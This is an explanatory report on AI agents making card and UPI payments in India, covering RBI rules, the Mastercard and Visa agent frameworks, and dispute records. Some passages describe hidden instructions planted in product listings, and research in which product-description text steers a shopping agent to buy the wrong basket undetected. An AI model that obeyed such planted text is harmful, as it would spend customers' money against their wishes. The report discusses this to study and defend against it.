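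The RBI's wording seems to imply that an instruction signed in advance does not satisfy the ordinary rule. It requires the customer to authenticate the transaction, and on Monday there was no transaction, only a condition that might never be met. E-mandates are a stronger objection. The RBI created a separate exemption, with its own limits and warnings, for later payments that the customer approves in advance, but only if they are recurring. It would hardly have needed that exemption if any instruction signed in advance satisfied the ordinary rule.

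An e-mandate doesn't help with the perfume either, because the purchase happens only once and the first payment under an e-mandate needs an additional authentication check. The bank also has to notify the customer at least 24 hours before charging the card, and the discount may end during that wait.

Most likely, the agent can watch the price by itself but must wake the cardholder or wait until morning to pay. The cardholder could avoid this by giving the agent a gift card for that shop. On UPI, a feature called Reserve Pay lets customers approve one spending limit for a merchant and then make several purchases without entering a PIN each time, according to Entrackr's *Razorpay and NPCI bring agentic payments to Claude*. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) reported that a planned system might eventually let agents respond to discounts, but eight days later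 Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported that the system had been paused.

The central bank itself has asked what an instruction to an agent authorises. In a speech that the RBI published on 7 December 2026, deputy governor Swaminathan J. gave the example of a customer who asks an AI assistant to analyse monthly spending. According to IANS's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026), he asked whether this request also authorised the assistant to make purchases or move money. He then asked how a bank could distinguish a payment the customer had authorised from one that an agent made with genuine credentials but without the customer intending it.

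Swaminathan wanted institutions to establish what each agent may do, enforce those limits and let customers revoke the agent's authority. He did not oppose greater autonomy as long as safeguards kept pace. Industry speakers at a financial conference in October had also said adoption depended on verifying agents' identities and permissions, according to Business Standard's *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (2026).

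Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) described another RBI proposal, a November draft that would let customers choose a second adult to approve transfers above a limit. If that person did not approve a transfer within an hour, the bank would cancel it. The draft excludes merchant payments and recurring mandates, so it would not directly affect shopping agents.

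### Repeating a monthly order

With an ordinary bank card, agents can pay on their own most freely under e-mandates, which are customers' advance permissions for recurring charges such as a streaming subscription or a phone bill. RBI's *Digital Payments* (2026), issued on 21 April, sets the current rules for cards, prepaid products and UPI.

The customer registers the mandate by passing an additional authentication check, which can also approve the first payment. Later payments of up to ₹15,000 each do not need the check. The limit is ₹1,00,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. The ₹15,000 limit is about four times the average Indian credit card payment, so it would cover most household orders.

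An agent might use a mandate to order groceries from Instamart on the fifth of each month. The amount can vary, but the bank must let the cardholder set a maximum, such as ₹3,000. At least 24 hours before each charge, the bank tells the cardholder the merchant's name, the amount and the time. The cardholder can cancel that payment or the whole mandate by passing another authentication check. If the cardholder does nothing, the payment can go ahead, and the bank sends a second notification afterwards.

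The advance notice would make it harder for the agent to respond to changing prices. If the bank has announced a charge of ₹2,340 and the shop then runs out of eggs, the final bill may be different. The framework doesn't cover late changes to the amount, or an agent that changes what it buys each month. It clearly allows the amount to vary, so different groceries from the same shop may be acceptable. But using one mandate to buy from whichever shop is cheapest would be harder to treat as a recurring payment, since customers normally give each merchant its own mandate.

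Cardholders should also choose the maximum carefully, because under the framework, any other limits they have set don't apply to e-mandate payments. Someone who relies on a low general spending limit to control an agent could therefore find that it doesn't cover the monthly order.

The April 2026 framework replaced eight circulars but did not exempt AI agents. According to its footnotes, it made two additions. Banks must explain how to complain in the notification they send after a payment, and customers' existing mandates can continue when the bank reissues a card. As with tokens, replacing the card may therefore not stop an agent's purchases.

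### What "authenticated" meant in New Delhi

Mastercard's one-sentence newsroom entry on the demonstration does not define "fully authenticated". Mastercard (2026) had also used "authenticated" for its first agent purchases in Australia almost three weeks earlier, so the term is probably the company's general description of Agent Pay purchases rather than a reference to a particular Indian rule.

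In a Singapore announcement from March, Mastercard said that Agent Pay explicitly records the consumer's consent and secures "purchase confirmation" with passkeys. The company had earlier said that its framework verified both the user and the AI in the New Delhi purchase. "Authenticated" thus seems to cover the customer's consent and the identities of the customer and the agent.

The RBI defines a factor as a credential of the customer, so an agent's registration with Mastercard does not count towards India's two-factor requirement and cannot replace the customer's fingerprint or a code texted to the customer.

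Rajput told Panda that users must explicitly allow the use of their tokens and passkeys, which suggests more human control than some press accounts do. AI News described a purchase made without opening an app or typing a card number, which makes the agent sound highly autonomous, and The Mainstream wrote that agents could "independently make purchases".

These accounts are compatible. A passkey prompt can appear on the phone during a conversation with an agent, so the customer can approve a payment without opening a shopping app or typing a card number. A journalist could accurately say that purchase involved no app and no card details, even if the customer touched a fingerprint sensor.

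Rajput's word "allow" could refer to permission given during setup or before every payment. A customer can give an agent lasting permission to use a token, but with a passkey, the phone has to check the user each time it signs a challenge. If Mastercard used passkeys to confirm the New Delhi purchases, as it described in Singapore, a person was almost certainly present to approve them. If it used passkeys only to enroll the cards, the agent could have made the payments later by itself, but they would have needed an exemption or another form of two-factor authentication.

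The cardholder probably approved each payment. A one-off purchase from an Indian merchant with an Indian bank card would normally need two authentication factors, and no report mentions an exemption for the demonstration. If so, the agent had considerable freedom to search, choose a product and complete the checkout, but could not spend the money without the cardholder's approval.

Mastercard's executives said that a wider release depended on regulatory approval, which is some evidence that the purchases did not all use an authentication method the rules already allowed. But the approval may have been for more autonomous payments, or for something else, such as using one token at several shops.

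Juspay's view also supports the more cautious interpretation. Five weeks after Juspay took part in the demonstration, its head of sales told the merchants' conference that agents were helping people find products and check out, while humans remained involved in authentication and important confirmations. According to MPAI, he thought full autonomy was still a few years away.

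## How merchants recognise an agent and take its order

Even with a cardholder's approval, an agent can't buy anything if the shop blocks it before checkout. Online shops block many automated visitors because some bots copy prices for competitors, buy up scarce stock or try out stolen passwords. A shopping agent looks a lot like these bots because it also reads pages and fills in forms automatically, often from a data centre.

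The usual ways of spotting bots don't help much. According to Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a technical guide for merchants, agents run on cloud computers whose network addresses change often, so a list of approved addresses soon goes out of date. Browsers and bots also send a line of text describing themselves, but anyone can copy it. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask visitors to prove they are human, block legitimate agents along with other bots.

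### Mastercard's Agent Pay Acceptance Framework

In October 2025 Fourez announced the Agent Pay Acceptance Framework, which lets a shop recognise agents that Mastercard has approved, ideally without writing any new code. Combined with the merchant guide, his description gives this sequence:

1. Mastercard certifies the agent. It checks that the agent confirms the customer's identity, gets explicit permission to buy, pays with tokens, passes on exactly what the customer asked for and follows privacy rules. It then adds the agent to a registry.
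2. The agent creates a pair of linked keys, as a phone does for a passkey. It keeps the private key and places the public key in Mastercard's online directory.
3. The agent signs each request it sends to a shop's website. The signature covers the shop's web address, the page, the times when the signature starts and stops being valid, a random number and a tag that marks the request as coming from an Agent Pay agent.
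4. The shop, or a company working for it, fetches the public key and verifies the signature. It rejects a signature that has expired, that lasts longer than eight minutes or that repeats a random number from the past eight minutes. Someone who copies a signed request therefore can't send it again.
5. The agent chooses the goods and enters its agentic token in the normal checkout form.
6. The shop's payment company sends the token through the card network as usual. The issuer can tell from the token that an agent made the payment.

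The signing method is called Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, now has a working group on it. Mastercard recommends that merchants leave the checks in step 4 to Cloudflare or a similar company, so that a merchant only has to change a setting.

The shop recognises the agent by its signature, and the bank recognises it by its token. A shop that ignores signatures can still take the payment, and the bank will know an agent was involved. But if the agent logged in to a customer's Instamart account and used the card saved there, the payment would look like the customer's own. Mastercard therefore bars agents from using cards that customers have saved with merchants. If the New Delhi demonstration followed this rule, the "stored" card details mentioned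 in reports of it were presumably the agent's own tokens.

In Mastercard's sample request, the signature covers the address of the page but not what the agent types there, such as the quantity. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* describes a separate fingerprint of the payment details that agents send with the request, but merchants don't have to check it.

Merchants who build their own checks can't rely on the guide's examples as written. The sample request is valid for an hour, so it would fail the eight-minute test. The sample program accepts only Visa's tags, so a merchant who copied it would reject Mastercard's agents.

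Indian merchants face a further problem because an agent usually can't complete 3-D Secure, the standard bank check that asks for a texted code. Mastercard advises merchants to skip that check for verified agents, or to expect it to fail, and makes the agent's operator responsible for confirming the cardholder's identity, for example with a passkey. An Indian merchant can't rely on this advice unless the card's issuer accepts the operator's check as two-factor authentication. For delayed purchases, Mastercard tells agents to verify the cardholder in advance rather than when the payment happens, but the RBI's wording seems to rule this out for one-off purchases.

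### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa worked with Cloudflare on a very similar system. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, describes both networks' systems from Cloudflare's perspective. Visa's Rajagopal described other parts of Visa's programme at the merchants' conference in March.

| | Mastercard Agent Pay | Visa |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the agent | Mastercard | Visa |
| Where shops find its public key | Mastercard's directory | Visa's directory |
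| How the agent signs requests | Web Bot Auth | Web Bot Auth |
| Tag on the request | The same one for browsing and paying | One for browsing and another for paying |
| Card credential | Token for one agent | Token for one agent |
| Record of the customer's wishes | Signed record, called Verifiable Intent | Payment instructions that the customer confirms with a fingerprint or face scan |

The clearest difference between Visa's and Mastercard's systems is in their tags. Visa has separate tags for browsing and paying, so a shop can let an agent look at prices but refuse it at the checkout. With Mastercard's single tag, the shop has to work out what the agent is doing from the page it requests. Lohe and Allen wrote in October 2025 that both systems had separate tags, so Mastercard may have changed its design since.

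Like Mastercard, Visa wants shops to take part without new code, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. Both systems can tell a shop which customer an agent is working for and let the shop specify how it wants the agent to pay. Because both networks use Web Bot Auth, one service can check agents from either, and Cloudflare planned a single setting that would admit them all. American Express has also adopted Web Bot Auth.

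### Know Your Agent

Payment companies call this kind of vetting "Know Your Agent", after the "Know Your Customer" checks that banks run before opening an account. At the March conference, a panel that included speakers from Mastercard and Juspay expected agents to need lasting identities and defined permissions. According to MPAI, the panel thought a payment agent should be limited to particular types of merchant, a maximum amount and stated uses.

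With a shared check, an agent's operator would not need separate approval from each card network. The common signing method is a step towards one, but Mastercard, Visa and American Express still run separate certification programmes. In September 2025, Mastercard named Antom, the merchant payments business of Singapore-based Ant International, among the companies helping it bring agent payments to online merchants. That announcement covered payments in general and did not set out a joint vetting scheme with Visa.

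Many agents will have no approval from a card network. ChatGPT's agent signs its requests with a general tag, which shows that OpenAI operates it but not that Mastercard or Visa has certified it. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw run on people's own computers and often don't sign their requests. Mastercard advises shops to let these agents browse freely and to add safeguards at checkout, such as an account login or a purchase limit. The advice is sensible, although Mastercard earns money from card payments and so benefits when shops let more buyers in.

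### Operating a website or calling an interface

An agent can order in two ways. The first is to use the shop's website. The agent takes screenshots or reads the page's code, then clicks buttons and fills in forms as a person would. This works at almost any shop, but an unusual menu or a pop-up can make the agent fail.

Alternatively, the merchant can provide an interface for software. The agent then sends a structured request, such as a search for basmati rice, and gets back a list of products and prices. Less can go wrong because the agent doesn't have to navigate a page. Mastercard expects the highest success rates from such interfaces but still tells most merchants to improve their websites first, because the standards are changing.

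Swiggy already has an interface of this kind, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside services. Swiggy says it has separate servers for restaurant meals, Instamart groceries and table bookings, with 35 tools in total for tasks such as searching a menu or changing a basket. In its launch announcement, Swiggy said users of ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants could add a web address in their settings and then order from more than 40,000 Instamart products.

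The card payment in New Delhi almost certainly didn't go through the public version of this interface. Swiggy's *Pay in Chat* (2026), a developer announcement from July, says customers could previously pay for such orders only in cash. The update added UPI, with cash as the fallback, and the announcement doesn't mention cards. An order now stays provisional until the payment succeeds, so an agent can't treat an unpaid order as complete.

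Swiggy may have used a private version of its interface at the summit. On the day of the demonstration, Cashfree (2026) launched Cashfree Here, which lets businesses take payments inside ChatGPT and Claude. It said it had unveiled the product at the summit with Mastercard and Swiggy. Three days later, Razorpay (2026) announced a small pilot that let people order from Swiggy, Zomato and Zepto inside Claude and pay through UPI. Swiggy's public interface could not yet take UPI either, so Swiggy was evidently willing to make special arrangements for partners.

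The Razorpay pilot may also explain why WhiteSight's newsletter named Zomato and Zepto as merchants in Mastercard's demonstration. Both companies were at the summit as part of a different agent payment project, and the two projects would have been easy to confuse.

Judging by the dates and the companies involved, the Swiggy purchase probably took place in a chat, with Cashfree handling the payment. Mastercard may have used a different method for other merchants, such as Tira or Vi. AI News reported that the agent "assessed the website", which sounds more like using an ordinary shop page than ordering in a chat.

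It is also unclear whether any merchant in New Delhi checked an agent's signature. Biometric Update reported only that the purchases were in line with the Agent Pay framework. The merchants knew the agent was coming, so even a successful check would be little evidence of how well a shop can pick out a good agent among thousands of unknown bots.

### What the aggregators contribute

Suppose 1,000 shops want to take orders from five AI assistants. If each shop built its own payment connection to each assistant, they would need 5,000 connections. With one aggregator, the shops need 1,000 connections, most of which already exist, and the aggregator needs five more. The aggregator can also handle the token, the customer's authentication and later changes to the card networks' rules for all the shops at once.

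Cashfree's product page, *Agentic Payments*, lists, for example, a feature that lets an agent read the order on Cashfree's payment page and bring up the payment options. The feature uses WebMCP, a proposed standard for describing a web page's functions to agents. Merchants that use this payment page get the feature by default, and the shopper still approves the payment with a UPI PIN.

Mastercard's choice of four aggregators was therefore more important for a wider release than its choice of four merchants. If Cashfree, Juspay, PayU and Razorpay can all process agentic tokens, many Indian shops could accept them with little work. But the reports don't explain what each aggregator did, and PayU's role is especially unclear. They also don't show which aggregator worked with which merchant, except in Cashfree's announcement with Swiggy.

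An aggregator knows the amount of an order, but it normally has no list of which lipsticks Tira has in stock or when they could arrive. Somebody still has to give the agent that information in a form it can use.

Juspay's Ishan Sharma did not think the aggregators' systems were ready for full autonomy either. At the March conference, he argued that India's payment systems rely on fixed rules and receive little information about the context of a purchase, which makes it hard to establish what a customer intended or settle a dispute about it. He said the industry also had to define consent for autonomous spending and keep enough records to reconstruct an agent's instructions. Juspay sells payment software and would benefit if agents became popular, which gives his caution some credibility.

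### How ready merchants' websites are

The best figures on merchants' readiness come from North America. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can reach a shop's pages, whether the pages contain enough information to decide on a purchase, and whether evidence would remain of the terms the agent saw.

On 30 September 2026, a simple program and an automated browser visited 555 websites belonging to merchants that two payment processors publicly name as clients. Both openly identified themselves as bots. At 105 sites, or 18.9 per cent, neither could read the home page. The share was 8 per cent for sports and venue sites, 29 per cent for retailers and 43 per cent for travel companies, although the travel group had only 35 sites. Some of these failures were technical faults, and others may have been blocks on foreign visitors, since all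 the visits came from Ontario, Canada.

The researchers looked more closely at an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service. For each, they set a realistic task with a firm budget and a condition about refunds or cancellation. The airline, resort and hotel blocked the self-declared bots from their offer pages, but all three admitted an ordinary browser that an AI assistant operated while a person approved each step.

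Even after gaining access to the sites, the researchers couldn't confirm that any of the four offers met the customer's conditions. The resort, for instance, listed a nightly rate that included a compulsory charge but did not mention tax, so an agent could not tell whether the stay fitted the budget. The agent could still reject the offer because the cancellation terms were clear and unsuitable. At all four sites, the only evidence of the terms before purchase was the agent's own record.

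The largest test of purchase information covered 330 online stores selling in the United States and Canada. A program ran 38 checks on each store for each of the two bots. With the simple bot, the program could work out the full price at only 18 stores. It failed at 178, because of tax at 137 and shipping at 41, and the result was inconclusive at the rest.

The researchers also scored each site out of 100, but a score can be unreliable when much of a site is hidden. Two sites in the closer study scored 50, one on 15 per cent of the evidence and the other on 90 per cent, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 for the first and from 45 to 55 for the second. The researchers therefore ranked a store only if they had at least 90 per cent of the evidence overall and 80 per cent in each category. Of the 330 stores, 115 qualified with at least one bot, and their median score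 was about 89 or 90.

These results are a rough guide. When an AI model reviewed 192 of the program's verdicts on prices, delivery and returns, it agreed with only 62 per cent, and most of the program's errors made the stores look worse than they were. But 240 of the 330 stores came from lists supplied by a company that runs a shopping agent, so they may have been easier for agents to use than most.

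The tests also used unsigned, unregistered bots. A shop that blocked them might admit an agent carrying Mastercard's or Visa's approval, so the 18.9 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how often Agent Pay would fail. The price results don't fully apply to India either. The printed maximum price on packaged goods there includes tax, which removes one common difference between the listed price and the checkout total, but delivery and handling fees can still change that total.

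### Agent Connect and control over the sale

Mastercard has since begun to handle the part of the sale that aggregators leave to merchants. On 9 September 2026, it announced Agent Connect, which lets merchants offer their products to several AI agents through a single connection (Mastercard, 2026). An agent can search a merchant's catalogue, fill a basket, confirm the final price with tax and shipping, and pay with a card from any network. If merchants supply accurate figures, this would close the price gap that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found.

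Mastercard also expanded Agent Suite for Merchants, a set of tools and consulting services for shops that want to build their own shopping agents or prepare their product information for other companies' agents. The shops will be able to start from a design by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Much of the announcement describes plans, and Agent Connect is starting in the United States. None of the ten companies that Hindustan Times listed for the New Delhi demonstration is among the partners.

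The announcement repeatedly promises merchants control over prices, their brand and customer relationships. Merchants have good reason to worry about all three. Someone who opens the Instamart app sees Swiggy's offers and suggestions and may add something to the basket on impulse, while someone who asks ChatGPT for groceries might hardly notice which shop supplied them. Sharma warned that assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could become a new kind of marketplace and compete with merchants' own agents for "customer ownership". He also thought small sellers might benefit, because reaching customers through agents could cost less than building an online shop.

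According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Expands Agentic Suite to Help Merchants Scale AI Shopping*, 46 per cent of merchants in a survey named pricing and the final price among the functions they were least willing to let AI agents handle. An agent working for the customer can look for a cheaper seller every time, regardless of where it bought before.

Advertising may suffer as well. Shops sell banners and prominent places in their search results, but an agent that receives a plain list of products may ignore both. The company running the agent then partly decides which product comes first. Sellers are already trying to influence that choice. Speakers from the security company Kaspersky told the March conference that some product listings contain hidden instructions for AI agents.

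Swiggy tries to keep control through the terms of its interface. Its *Here's How It Works* requires developers to apply for access and bars them from hiding Swiggy's brand, misrepresenting its prices or manipulating its rankings. It also bars them from using the interface for "competitive intelligence or benchmarking". That rule seems to be aimed at rivals, but it could be read to cover an agent that compares Instamart's price for rice with another shop's before buying.

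Shops without such terms may have to rely on the courts to keep unwanted agents out. According to Mastercard's playbook, an American federal court ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity* in March 2026 that a customer's consent does not give an agent permission to enter a shop's systems. But de Valois-Franklin and colleagues report that in August an appeals court threw out a retailer's preliminary injunction against a shopping agent, apparently in the same case. Neither ruling binds Indian courts.

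## Mistaken purchases, fraud and who bears the loss

A purchase can go wrong even if the shop recognises the agent and the bank recognises the cardholder. In an interview with Hindustan Times about the New Delhi demonstration, Mastercard's Nitendra Rajput named three risks.

Rajput's first concern was that an agent might optimise for the wrong thing, such as speed, at the customer's expense. It might choose the shop with the fastest delivery when the customer would have waited a day to save ₹200. He also described errors that carry over from one automated step to the next. If an agent misread a recipe for four people as one for 40, it could buy ten times too much food and then treat that order as the household's normal weekly shop. He also warned that users may rely on agents so heavily that they stop checking them.

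Over-reliance on agents matters a great deal for who pays, though Biometric Update left it out of its report on the interview. Indian payment rules depend on customers to approve purchases and report fraud quickly, which they are less likely to do well once they stop checking what their agents buy. In November, Hindustan Times reported that people who start shopping through agents tend to keep using them, and that the habit is forming quickly.

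Rajput proposed explainable systems, continuous monitoring, independent audits and human oversight. These could prevent some mistakes and catch others early. The published interview doesn't cover who should pay when a mistake still causes a loss.

### Signed records of what the shopper authorised

When a customer disputes an ordinary online purchase, the merchant can show what was in the basket when the customer paid. When an agent makes the purchase, the customer's request may exist only in a chat that neither the merchant nor the bank can see. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) partly to provide better evidence. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls its signed records "mandates", but they are unrelated to the RBI's e-mandates.

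If the customer is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant sends back a signed copy of the checkout.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the payment companies. Both include a hash, a short code calculated from the merchant's signed checkout. If anyone changes the basket, the hash no longer matches.
3. A trusted screen shows the customer the purchase. Ordinary code has to run this screen, not an AI model, which makes it harder for a faulty agent to misrepresent what the customer is approving.
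4. The customer approves, and the customer's key signs both mandates.
5. The company that supplies the card token checks the payment mandate and releases the token. The merchant checks the checkout mandate and takes the payment.
6. The merchant and its payment processor send back receipts that refer to the mandates.

According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, a trusted company that provides the agent can use its own key to sign in the customer's place in step 4. That signature would be weaker evidence in a dispute, because the company vouching for the customer's approval might also have provided the software that made the mistake.

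If the customer won't be present, they sign limits in advance. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* can limit which merchants the agent uses and which items it buys. The signed limits also contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the final mandates itself, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the customer's limits.

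Mastercard's equivalent is Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced it on 5 March, 16 days after the New Delhi demonstration. The purchases there might have used an early version, but no report mentions one. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, sets out four kinds of signed record:

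| Record | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card identity | The company that supplies the payment credential | The customer's identity, the card's last four digits and the public key of the customer's device | About a year |
| Approval of a finished basket | The customer's device | The final checkout and payment details | About 15 minutes |
| Permission to shop later | The customer's device | The customer's limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
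| Purchase under that permission | The agent | The final checkout and payment details | About 5 minutes |

The customer waiting for a perfume to fall below ₹4,500 could sign the third record on Monday, and the agent could sign the fourth when the price fell. The customer would probably still have to approve the payment, but the records would show what the customer had asked for and when.

Both companies have given their designs to the FIDO Alliance, where a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using them as a starting point for shared specifications. In India, Cashfree has also been working on ways to link a customer's intent to the payment, according to Hindustan Times.

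### Using the records in a dispute

If a customer denies ordering ₹640 of groceries, an investigator using AP2 first checks the signatures, then recalculates the hash from the merchant's checkout and confirms that both mandates refer to it. Each receipt must also match its mandate. If everything matches, the records are good evidence that the customer's key was used to approve that basket at that price. If the signed limit was ₹500, the same records could help the customer by showing that the merchant and payment companies should have refused the order.

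The records may be harder to get than to check. The payment companies keep the payment mandate, but only the agent and the merchant are expected to have the checkout mandate, which covers the goods. This protects the customer's privacy, but a bank may have to ask one side of the dispute for the main evidence. AP2 does not yet include an automatic way to request that evidence, and it does not specify how long anyone must keep it.

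Fourez wrote that Verifiable Intent would give all parties a clear audit trail, allowing them to resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". The trail should help them establish what happened faster, but fairness depends on who has to pay, and both specifications leave dispute resolution to others.

PayPal, which plans to support AP2, wants real-world parties such as the user, the merchant or the issuer to be accountable, not the agent. It makes sense not to blame software, but PayPal's examples also omit the agent platform, the company that runs the agent. Mastercard's specification lists liability for an agent's actions among the risks that these platforms face.

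### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key approved a record, but not that the record matched what the customer wanted. Under AP2, the agent interprets the customer's request and writes the mandates, and the specification does not cover how it should do this. If the agent misunderstands the request, the customer may sign a mandate containing that mistake.

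For example, suppose the customer asks for a 100 ml bottle of the perfume for under ₹4,500. The agent records only the shop and the maximum price, then buys a 30 ml bottle for ₹4,400. The purchase is within both limits, so it passes the checks. Recording the size might not help, because Mastercard's software can enforce limits on the amount, payee and merchant but treats descriptions such as brand, colour and size as background information. A signed list of permitted items would offer better protection if it identified the exact bottle.

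Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that someone could exploit this gap deliberately. Ordinary text in a product description could steer an agent towards a basket that passed every AP2 check but no longer matched the user's request. The weakness appeared in 17 Google models, three unrelated agent frameworks and Google's own consumer assistant, so switching to another model may not solve it. In one type of test, the agent bought a more expensive product and the records contained no trace of interference, so a bank could not tell from them whether the agent had been manipulated or the customer had wanted that product.

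The researchers also built a defence that limits the agent's authority to the signed request and asks the user to confirm any spending outside it. This seems sensible, but it depends on the user reading the prompt, a habit Rajput worried people would lose.

A genuine signature can also authorise a payment the customer didn't intend if someone uses it twice or in the wrong place. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) simulated such misuse at eBay in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. A system that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks. A version that also checked each payment's context and accepted each authorisation only once stopped them all, which is unsurprising because it was designed to stop these particular attacks. Checking a payment took only about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 payments a second, so speed is a poor reason to omit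 the extra checks.

Version 0.2 of AP2 addresses part of this problem by tying each payment mandate to one checkout. It also bars an agent from presenting another set of signed limits unless it has received a rejection for the last one. But a compromised agent might ignore that rule, so payment companies would be wise to enforce it themselves.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the wider research and identified 12 ways a failure in one part of an agent payment system can cause harm in another. They concluded that current payment protocols leave gaps in authorisation. Their review focuses on blockchains and payments between software services, so it's only a rough guide to card purchases. Mastercard's Ohanian and Fanning (2026), in *Before the music stops*, argued that trust in agents will depend on shared industry security standards because individual fixes won't be enough.

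### Why agents may confuse fraud scoring

Card networks and banks also look for fraud by giving each payment a risk score. Mastercard trains its AI models on more than 160 billion transactions a year, according to Hindustan Times. Rajput said that several AI engines assess fraud in parallel and that Mastercard adjusts its models to Indian conditions.

Fraud models commonly use data on how a customer behaves over time, including where they shop, at what hours and how much they spend. They also detect links between accounts. If 40 cards are suddenly used for purchases on the same device, a criminal may have bought a batch of stolen card numbers.

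A legitimate purchase by an agent can look suspicious. The agent may buy at 3 a.m. from a shop the customer has never used, because that is when the price fell. An agent company may also make purchases for thousands of customers from the same few data centres, so their cards appear to share a device. Rajput told Hindustan Times that shared devices and short transaction histories already make fraud harder to judge in rural and semi-urban India. Agents could cause the same problems for wealthier customers in big cities.

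Small changes in accuracy can affect many people. If agents make 10,000 payments, ten of them fraudulent, and the model wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones, about 200 customers face a declined payment or an extra check. If agents' unusual behaviour doubles that rate, the number rises to about 400 with no increase in fraud.

An agentic token should help because it shows the bank that an agent is shopping. The bank can then compare the payment with other agents' purchases instead of the customer's own habits. But the bank will have few of these purchases to compare it with at first, and a bank that becomes too tolerant of odd purchases by agents will miss more fraud.

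A fraud model may not detect a manipulated agent. If the agent buys the wrong perfume from a shop the customer often uses, at a typical price and with a valid token, very little about the payment is unusual. The RBI suggests that issuers explore using DigiLocker, the government's digital document service, to confirm risky payments, but that only helps if something about the payment looks risky.

Mastercard's public position on fraud in agent payments seems to have changed. Aggarwal said at the summit that the underlying technologies were much the same for agents and people, and Asianet Newsable's *Mastercard ready for new era of AI-powered payments, says Gautam Aggarwal* shows that he was discussing fraud. By the end of July, Renascence's *Mastercard Rebuilds Fraud Logic for Agentic AI Payments* (2026) reported that the company was restructuring its fraud detection so that legitimate agents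 could make payments. Renascence is a news digest and a fairly weak source, but the change would make sense, because a system that treats automated behaviour as a warning sign needs some adjustment before it can accept payments from legitimate agents.

### Card disputes

A cardholder who objects to a payment normally complains to the issuer. If the card network's rules allow it, the issuer can start a chargeback to reclaim the money from the acquirer. The acquirer usually takes it from the merchant, who can accept the loss or send evidence that the payment was valid. If the two banks still disagree, the network can decide.

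The usual grounds for a chargeback include a payment the cardholder didn't authorise, goods that never arrived and goods that differ from their description. An agent's misunderstanding doesn't fit any of these well, because the merchant may have sent exactly what the agent ordered and the cardholder may have approved the payment.

Card networks normally move the cost of fraud from the merchant to the issuer when the merchant has used 3-D Secure. Mastercard advises merchants to skip that check for verified agents, so merchants need to know whether the agent's own check of the cardholder gives them the same protection. If it doesn't, a merchant who follows Mastercard's advice could have to pay for fraud it had no way of detecting.

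Mastercard's executives have acknowledged that such questions remain open. In January, *Inside agentic commerce* (Reiskind, McWaters and Vale, 2026) described intent, fraud prevention and accountability as challenges the industry was still tackling. The Miami Herald's *Mastercard CEO shares grave concerns over AI agentic commerce* reported that chief executive Michael Miebach had also focused on unresolved consumer protection problems.

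### Indian rules on losses

The Reserve Bank of India's 2025 authentication directions give Indian cardholders their clearest protection. If a payment that doesn't comply with them causes a loss, the issuer must compensate the customer in full, without objection. The directions don't make an exception for payments that an agent started.

If the payment followed the directions, the customer must rely on the RBI's separate rules on fraud. The existing framework dates from 2017 and covers unauthorised electronic payments, including online card payments. The customer bears no loss if the bank was at fault, or if the fault lay elsewhere in the system and the customer reported the payment within three working days. Customers who were negligent, for example by sharing their payment credentials, bear the loss until they report it.

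On 24 June 2026 the RBI replaced this framework with a broader one for electronic payments that customers make from 1 January 2027. Fox Mandal's *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions* (2026) explains that the new framework covers fraudulent transactions, not just unauthorised ones. Under the old wording, if a criminal tricked a customer into approving a payment, the bank could argue that the customer had authorised it. According to RBI (2026), the March draft also aimed to make banks process complaints faster and to introduce compensation for small losses.

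Outlook Money's *Who pays when a digital fraud takes place* (2026) reports that banks must resolve fraud complaints within 30 days and prove that a customer is liable. The 2017 framework already placed this burden of proof on banks, although the article's headline presents it as a change. The burden may become much more important for agent purchases, because a bank that wants to blame the customer will have to show what the customer told the agent, and it may not have that record.

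The RBI issued separate versions of the June rules for different kinds of bank. RegAlert's *Reserve Bank of India (Payments Banks - Responsible Business Conduct) Second Amendment Directions, 2026* summarises the version for payments banks, which take deposits but do not lend. Customers have no liability for bank negligence, or for breaches by third parties, if they report the problem within five days. Victims of small frauds, of up to ₹50,000, may receive compensation funded jointly by the RBI, the customer's bank and the bank that received the money. Outlook Money describes this compensation as limited, so victims may not recover their full loss. The rules for commercial banks, such as Axis Bank and RBL Bank, are probably similar, but details may differ.

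On 23 November the RBI published another draft, this time on preventing fraud. Business Today's *RBI proposes stronger digital payment safeguards* (2026) describes it as a shift in focus from compensating victims to preventing unauthorised payments. The November proposal to have a trusted person approve large transfers appears to be part of the same effort, but it excludes payments to merchants.

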